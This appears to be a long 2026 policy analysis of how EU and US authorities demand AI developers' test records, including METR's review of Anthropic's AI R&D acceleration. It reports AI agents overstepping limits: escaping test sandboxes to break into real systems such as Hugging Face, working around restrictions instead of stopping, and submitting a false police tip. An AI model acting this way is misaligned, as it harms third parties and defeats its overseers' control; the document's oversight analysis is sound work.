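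All four incidents occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The company had described milder forms of the same behavior in its safety reports, but its pre-release checks had not revealed anything this severe. It probably already had some of the evidence in storage when it wrote those reports. An examiner who compared the reports only with the results that staff had noticed would have found no discrepancy.

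### The October report and Google's disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes less damaging events. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

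In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These findings are consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements, which were narrower than they may have sounded. In September the company ruled out further incidents of similar severity to the four break-ins, but not every unwanted action. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that its monitors had found no model breaking out of its sandbox (the software that isolates a test) to reach outside resources. That statement covered tests run inside the company's own sandbox software. The result of a log search depends on which records were searched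 and what counted as a case, so an examiner who reads "we found no further cases" should ask about both.

Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, having mistakenly treated them as part of the exercise. Soares does not report how Google discovered this, so this case is weaker evidence about the value of stored logs than the others.

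| Event | Date of event | When the developer recognized it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message on the agents' board at OpenAI | 12 May | Investigation from 19 July, though one team noticed related activity in late May | 10 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 7 months |
| False police tip by Claude | July | About September | 2 months |

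If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after two months, its July search would have missed the earliest of the three incidents, which happened in January. Even a six-month retention period would probably have been too short.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The other major re-examination of 2026 concerned a number related to a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. The threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

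METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that they also saw the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

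The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of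 the current acceleration.

Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still claim that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. He says data on the company's unreleased models rule out that claim and raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier safety report, to about 1.9. California requires no transparency report for unreleased models, so an outsider could easily miss the evidence that matters most here.

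### The August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had already told the public. In a section on the risks of automating AI research, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR received was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

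METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report's "less than two" is true of 1.97, but most readers would picture something like 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

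This is the clearest example from 2026 of an outsider checking a published claim against a developer's confidential account. The two differed mainly in emphasis and in the uncertainty that the published claim left out. Rerunning the models would not have exposed this, so METR needed the document in which Anthropic had recorded its doubts. The EU's AI Office should be able to make similar comparisons, since signatories of the Code's safety chapter give it their full Model Reports.

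Anthropic's position changed quickly after the assessment. In early November it said in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, had concluded from the published part that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

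### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

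Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how it made its research twice as fast would help competitors, and if fast progress is itself the danger, publishing the account could make things worse. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers cannot separate the two motives. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and outsiders who might interpret it differently cannot see it.

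Outsiders can still test whether the published conclusions are consistent with each other. Cotra reasons that overall progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if better methods alone caused the doubling in the pace of progress, they would have to be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. To find better methods, researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor has to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of that range. Since easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, Cotra settles on about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported. The agreement is suggestive, but it rests on a simple model and the staff's impressions, so it cannot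 replace the missing evidence.

Access of this kind also depends on terms the developer accepts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

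By October, Anthropic had given METR more generous terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. For the separate investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

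Letting a regulator read the evidence in confidence would avoid much of the conflict over publication, because Anthropic's competitors wouldn't see it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also let two outside AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. They published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

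OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes that an OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to the company's work. Duball also reports that one of the three confirmed having been OpenAI's point of contact with Redwood Research and METR for the reviews of the incident.

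The two accounts are compatible, because a person whose job includes giving evaluators information can still exceed what the company has authorized. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the employees shared and what their instructions were. Even so, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Evaluators often learn which records to request from the staff who ran the tests, and those staff now have reason to worry about answering an unexpected question too fully.

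SB 53's whistleblower rules may do little to protect employees who share information with a private evaluator, even one the developer invited in, because the rules cover reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Employees are in a clearer position under an agreement like the one between Anthropic and METR, which expressly permits them to share confidential information.

### Who searched, and why the logs existed

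The logs contained facts that were missing from the original safety reports, and in several cases the victims did not know these facts either. But the developers did nearly all of the searching, and outsiders took part only with their permission. Competitors, journalists and the public can now read a good deal about these events, but the companies involved selected most of that information. The European Commission's information requests and the investigations by US authorities could change that.

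There is also no known case in which a statute caused a developer to keep the logs. Anthropic says it generally stores records of benchmark tests, which is a company practice. The EU and California retention rules described earlier do not clearly cover ordinary transcripts, and the Code's duty to keep information about serious incidents is of little help with an event nobody has noticed yet. A developer that deleted its transcripts every month could have truthfully reported in July that it had searched all its records and found nothing.

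## How the EU AI Office requests records and tests models

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can compel a developer to hand over its test records. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to test models, require changes and impose fines. The AI Office does most of this work, but the Commission issues the formal requests and decisions.

### Requesting documents and information

Under Article 91, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a formal request. The article sets no format or time limit for this dialogue. It is useful when the subject is a test result, because officials can learn which records the provider keeps and what it calls them. It also warns the provider that a formal request may follow.

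The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The text on the European Commission's website doesn't say how long the deadline must be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules for model tests and cases that may end in a fine. It allows the Commission to extend a deadline if the company asks before the deadline expires and gives good reasons, and if the delay would not harm the investigation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

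The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Test transcripts usually count as additional information, so the Commission has to connect them to a duty in the Act. The Act contains no general ban on false statements in safety reports, and wanting to check a published report would probably not be enough by itself. But a hacking test on one of the most capable models is normally part of the evaluation that Article 55 requires. The Commission can reasonably ask for the transcripts, the grading script and the discarded runs to check whether that evaluation met the state of the art. The case for demanding transcripts is weaker for an ordinary model, whose provider only has to document its testing and results.

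The provider or its EU representative must answer. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong. They must normally submit documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which has the legal force of a handwritten one and reveals any later change to the file. The Commission therefore has a fixed copy from the day of submission, but the signature does not protect against changes the provider made before then.

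The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request. It does so through a rapporteur, with authorisation from at least one third of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may refuse, but if it agrees, the information only has to be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. This could allow questions about a new kind of danger before anyone suspects a particular company of breaking the law.

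### Silence, false answers and fines

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The phrase doesn't appear in Article 91, but it has an established meaning in EU competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those laws, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request but not for staying silent. To compel an answer, it must adopt a formal decision.

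Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes similar steps under the AI Act. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Act itself is stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 91, and the article doesn't require a second request. The word "simple" therefore seems to describe how the AI Office prefers to begin, and a company that relied on the word's meaning in competition law would be taking a risk.

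The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the maximum is the same for giving a misleading answer about one test as for breaching the Act's main duties, a company has little to gain by lying about an evaluation it failed to do properly.

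The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take account of commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

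The requirement of intent or negligence also helps protect a company that deleted its transcripts before anyone asked for them, if no rule required it to keep them. Deleting them after receiving a request, or during a structured dialogue about the same test, would be much harder to defend. Article 91 does not expressly allow officials to order a company to preserve its records while they are still deciding what to request.

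### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks at EU level from one of the most capable models, and then it doesn't have to request documents first. The scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by issuing a "qualified alert", which requires a simple majority of its members.

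Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue with the company, this time about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the deadline. Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The implementing regulation is much more specific and includes the weights. It lists the following kinds of access, each shown here with an example of how an evaluator could use it.

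| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Rerun a published test on the version that customers use |
| Internal access | Test a variant without refusals, if staff can use one |
| Source code | See how the safeguards and the software that runs the model work |
| Weights | Compute a hash, or train the model further to draw out its full ability |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version the company is serving, and with what settings |
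| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Restart a run from the middle with different evidence |

The access may include everything the provider's own employees have, and the provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's output. For example, repeating a hacking test of 100 runs, in which the model writes 100,000 tokens per run, would take more than two days of continuous running at 50 tokens a second but less than three hours at 1,000 tokens a second.

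Even with all of this access, the AI Office cannot learn from a new test what the developer knew at release.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally finds them through an open call and can keep a standing list, but it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a public procurement procedure. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert under the regulation.

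That flexibility is probably necessary, because many organizations that know how to test these models, including METR and Irregular, have worked with the companies that make them. A provider can object in writing to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can request corrective measures under Article 93. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, as Soares reports, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but that companies can respond by claiming to have fixed the problem or switching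 to a different model.

In urgent situations, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation doesn't list every possible measure, so the Commission might try to order a company to preserve evidence. But the risk that a company will delete old transcripts would not usually meet the urgency requirement.

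### Logs and withdrawn versions

The European Commission's implementing regulation does not require a provider to log its own evaluations or to preserve a version that it has withdrawn.

Its only rule on logging lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The rule makes sense because a company that could read the Commission's test questions might train its next model on them, or adjust the current one during the test.

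If the provider doesn't log the test, the only record may be the one that the Commission or its experts keep, and the regulation doesn't specify what they must record or for how long. Experts must keep the sensitive information they receive intact and available to the Commission, but that duty doesn't clearly cover transcripts they produce themselves. If a company reported six successes in 100 runs and the Commission's test produced 30, the company would want to check whether the Commission had used better tools or a faulty grading script, but it would have no log of its own to consult. An encrypted log held by a third party would protect both sides, but the regulation doesn't provide for one.

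Neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly limits testing to models that are still on sale. If a company has retired a model but kept the weights, the Commission can at least argue that it may request access to them. If the company has deleted the weights, the Commission cannot test the model, and it can fine the company for failing to provide access only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

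The time limits for fines make this gap more serious. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct, or after it ends if it is continuing. Each step in an investigation, including a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

For example, if a company gives a misleading answer on 1 September 2026, the Commission can normally fine it until 1 September 2031. If the Commission sends another request about the matter on 1 June 2030, the deadline moves to 1 June 2035, and further steps could extend it to 1 September 2036. A model released on 1 September 2026 would be retired by early 2028 if the company followed the median timetable in Ku and Siddiqui's study. The Commission could therefore still have the right to fine the company years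 after it had lawfully deleted the evidence. Because the Commission has to prove the infringement, the loss of evidence would mostly help the company.

### Trade secrets and the right of reply

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It has the right to ask to see the Commission's file only after the findings arrive.

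The company gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it hires can normally see the unredacted file, but they may not share the contents with the company. Neither the company nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. If Hugging Face gave the Commission server logs of the July intrusion, OpenAI's outside experts could examine them in full, while its own engineers might see only a redacted copy.

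A company that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. The redactions hide the company's secrets from other companies, but the Commission still has the full text. The regulation doesn't give the public access to the file, so outsiders would depend on what the Commission published.

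The Commission can reopen a case if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This rule is sensible because a developer's first search can miss incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in only after it had published the results of its first search.

### The first requests

The Commission was discussing the break-ins with OpenAI and Anthropic before its new powers began, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The first formal requests to AI providers followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. He described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

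Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. This fits Mätzler's date, the Monday of that week. Some news reports suggest that the requests went out later. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes an announcement of 1 September, but the Commission was then describing requests it had already sent.

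Accounts also differ on who received which questions. A spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen, however, said that the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

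The most likely explanation is that more than 30 companies received some kind of request, but only a minority had to answer the security questions. The Code's safety chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have to meet the duties for the most capable models, which would also fit this explanation.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The security requests covered protection against model theft by people or by AI, and the access developers give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked how developers respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

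These questions are mainly about a company's practices. The answers could help the AI Office check a claim such as "independent experts tested the model before release", especially if it also asked the experts. A company could address every subject Virkkunen described without handing over the transcripts behind a published score. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

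The requests about the break-ins seem to have been separate. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

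Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin the same day that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects and she didn't name the recipients, so the speech doesn't establish that there was a second round. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes better evidence, a Bloomberg report of 4 December that dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected EU-based organizations. Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that some providers had not received the security questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those providers, though she didn't say so.

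Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information under Article 91. The Commission can test a model for compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It is unclear whether documents that a company volunteers count under either rule.

Bloomberg also reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, neither company faced a formal case. Opening one would begin the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not give the Commission new powers to gather evidence, since it can already send requests and conduct evaluations.

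The companies may have a defense because the known break-ins happened before 2 August, when the power to impose fines began, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show an infringement that continued or began after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected, or a misleading answer to the October requests.

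### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could raise a more basic objection, because the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the companies' internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" based on concepts such as placing a product on the market. It would make little sense to recall a model that no customer has received.

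The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout each model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the AI Office has the powers it needs. The Commission has already applied its view to one event in testing, the RubyGems incident, which it acknowledged OpenAI should have reported. Bloomberg's sources said the later break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

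The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Commission might also use, but the argument would be weak. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does outside the laboratory to gather data. The agent did operate in the real world, inside Hugging Face's live systems, but only after an accidental escape from a test that OpenAI had intended to isolate.

The best argument for the Commission is that Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and they do much of that work before release. If the Act did not cover anything that happened before release, the AI Office could hardly check whether developers had done the evaluations properly. A company could plausibly answer that the Act can require good documentation on the day of release without regulating how the laboratory worked before then. But the company would still have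 to document the tests and explain the results.

The dispute therefore matters more for penalties than for access to records. Once a company has placed a model on the EU market, the AI Office has a strong claim to the records of the company's pre-release tests, because they show whether it met its duties. A fine for letting an agent escape during one of those tests is harder to justify. The Commission's position is weakest for a research model that the company never intends to release, such as the one in one of Anthropic's incidents. Even then, the records might be relevant if the company used what it learned to assess a model it later sold.

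Pandit suggests examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises under the Code of Practice, which covers development before release and requires signatories to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Code cannot extend the scope of the Act, so breaking a promise does not automatically infringe the Act. But it would make it harder for a company to argue that it complied with the Act by following the Code.

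### Staff and technical capacity

Figures for the AI Office's staff vary because they count different groups. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office by 38 staff. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the 40 who worked on AI safety.

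Reading the 50,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take all 36 people nearly six weeks, and several companies release new models every few months. The office will have to use samples, automated searches and outside experts. It will also need people who can tell when an automated search has missed something, as Anthropic's first search did.

A focused review is much more manageable. METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in about 11 weeks with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. If the evaluation unit spent a tenth of its working year on projects of that size, it could complete five or six. That might be enough to check one important claim by each leading developer every year, if the staff have the right skills and the companies cooperate as fully as Anthropic did with METR.

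Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The adviser is apparently Professor Abate, who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself.

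Benifei told Soares that the office still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. The shortage of expertise may be harder to fix than the shortage of staff because, under the independence rules, the Commission must look closely at evaluators with recent ties to the companies, and those evaluators have much of the relevant experience.

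## How US authorities demand records

So far, US authorities have demanded test records from AI developers under general laws, most of them meant to protect consumers. An investigator can use these laws to ask for almost anything relevant to a possible violation, but usually needs a court order if the company refuses.

### California's subpoena to OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* dates the announcement to a Thursday, which was 1 October. According to Duball, the subpoena was meant to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. The state has described the demand only in general terms, but its later complaint gives a better idea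 of what investigators wanted. There, the California Department of Justice objects that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

Such a subpoena is usually based on California Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow it, which let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General can use these sections to demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and doesn't have to show first that the company broke the law.

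Nothing public indicates that Bonta invoked SB 53. The front page of the complaint cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state could try to use it against a breach of SB 53 too. It is in one way easier to use against a false safety claim than SB 53, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that the public was likely to be deceived, even if the company believed what it wrote. That law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people a statement reached.

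Bonta may also be able to rely on a contract. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from 2025, when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee's minutes would be good evidence of what the company knew before a release.

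A company that objects to a subpoena normally starts by negotiating a narrower one. It can argue that the demand is irrelevant, too vague or too burdensome, or that it covers confidential legal advice. If the company still refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a court to order compliance. Courts generally enforce a demand that is within the agency's authority, is reasonably specific and covers relevant documents. They should readily enforce a request for the logs of one named test, but might not enforce a request for the logs of every test the company ever ran.

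Bonta sued in mid-November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI had by then supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages that described selected incidents in broad terms. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

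This is only the state's account, and companies often take months to answer a large subpoena, so a limited response after seven weeks doesn't prove obstruction. The investigation produced OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, but the state cannot check that number without the underlying records. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get those records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that doesn't comply.

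### What Alabama asked for

Alabama has published its subpoena to OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, is dated 20 August and gave the company 25 days to answer 16 requests. Several requests cover the kinds of records that an examiner of a safety report would want.

| Alabama's request | Records it could cover |
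|---|---|
| All documents on the July intrusion and the testing that led to it | Transcripts, settings and scoring code |
| All materials on the unreleased model involved | Possibly the tested checkpoint |
| All materials on current and past tests of advanced hacking | Logs of other tests, including discarded runs |
| Safety measures during the testing | Network rules, alerts and monitoring records |
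| Staff concerns about the safety or security of any model testing | Emails, memos and objections at sign-off |

It is unclear whether the second request includes the model's weights. Alabama takes its definition of a document from the federal rules of evidence, which cover "numbers" set down in any form, and weights are numbers. A two-terabyte checkpoint would also fit on one of the external hard drives the state accepts. But most of the instructions concern emails and scanned pages, and Alabama would need expensive chips and specialist staff to run the model.

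The instructions on missing documents are more useful. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe the contents and explain why it no longer has it. If the document no longer exists, the company must also name who was responsible for destroying it and give the date, method and reason. An employee must swear that the search was diligent and the answer complete. A developer that deleted its transcripts would at least have to admit it, and the employee would take a personal risk by lying.

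Alabama also asks for a hash of each electronic file, but the company's staff or contractors compute it only when they process the file for delivery, so the hash cannot reveal earlier edits.

OpenAI responded publicly by promising to give the relevant authorities a technical report after finishing its own review, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company published its findings two days after Alabama announced the subpoena, but Alabama had asked for the underlying documents.

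Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, expects Alabama to share OpenAI's subpoena responses with other states. A group of 42 states was already investigating how OpenAI treats its users. Their June subpoena, described in TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, covers advertising, health data, children and older people, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Consumer law covers all of these subjects, while SB 53 barely addresses them.

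### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

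The FTC used civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that can require existing documents, written answers and testimony. A company that wants to contest one must first discuss its objections with FTC staff, then ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand no more than 20 days after receiving it. If the commission refuses and the company still doesn't comply, the FTC has to go to a federal court to enforce the demand. The European Commission, by contrast, doesn't have to go to court before fining a company for failing to answer a request, though the company can appeal.

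On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony is most useful for checking judgements. An executive who approved a statement that "the risk is low" can explain under oath which results they had seen and who disagreed. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organizations, which might hold their own copies of test records.

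OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm this, although OpenAI received a similar demand for documents.

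Anthropic's complaint points to a weakness of general powers, which is that officials choose whom to investigate. A reporting duty, by contrast, applies to every company above a threshold. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI safety incidents. Holding both roles might help the agency find the right cases, but it also makes political motives harder to rule out.

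### When a safety report deceives consumers

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. The FTC used this power on AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024, and on makers of companion chatbots in September 2025. It could use the same power to study how developers test their models.

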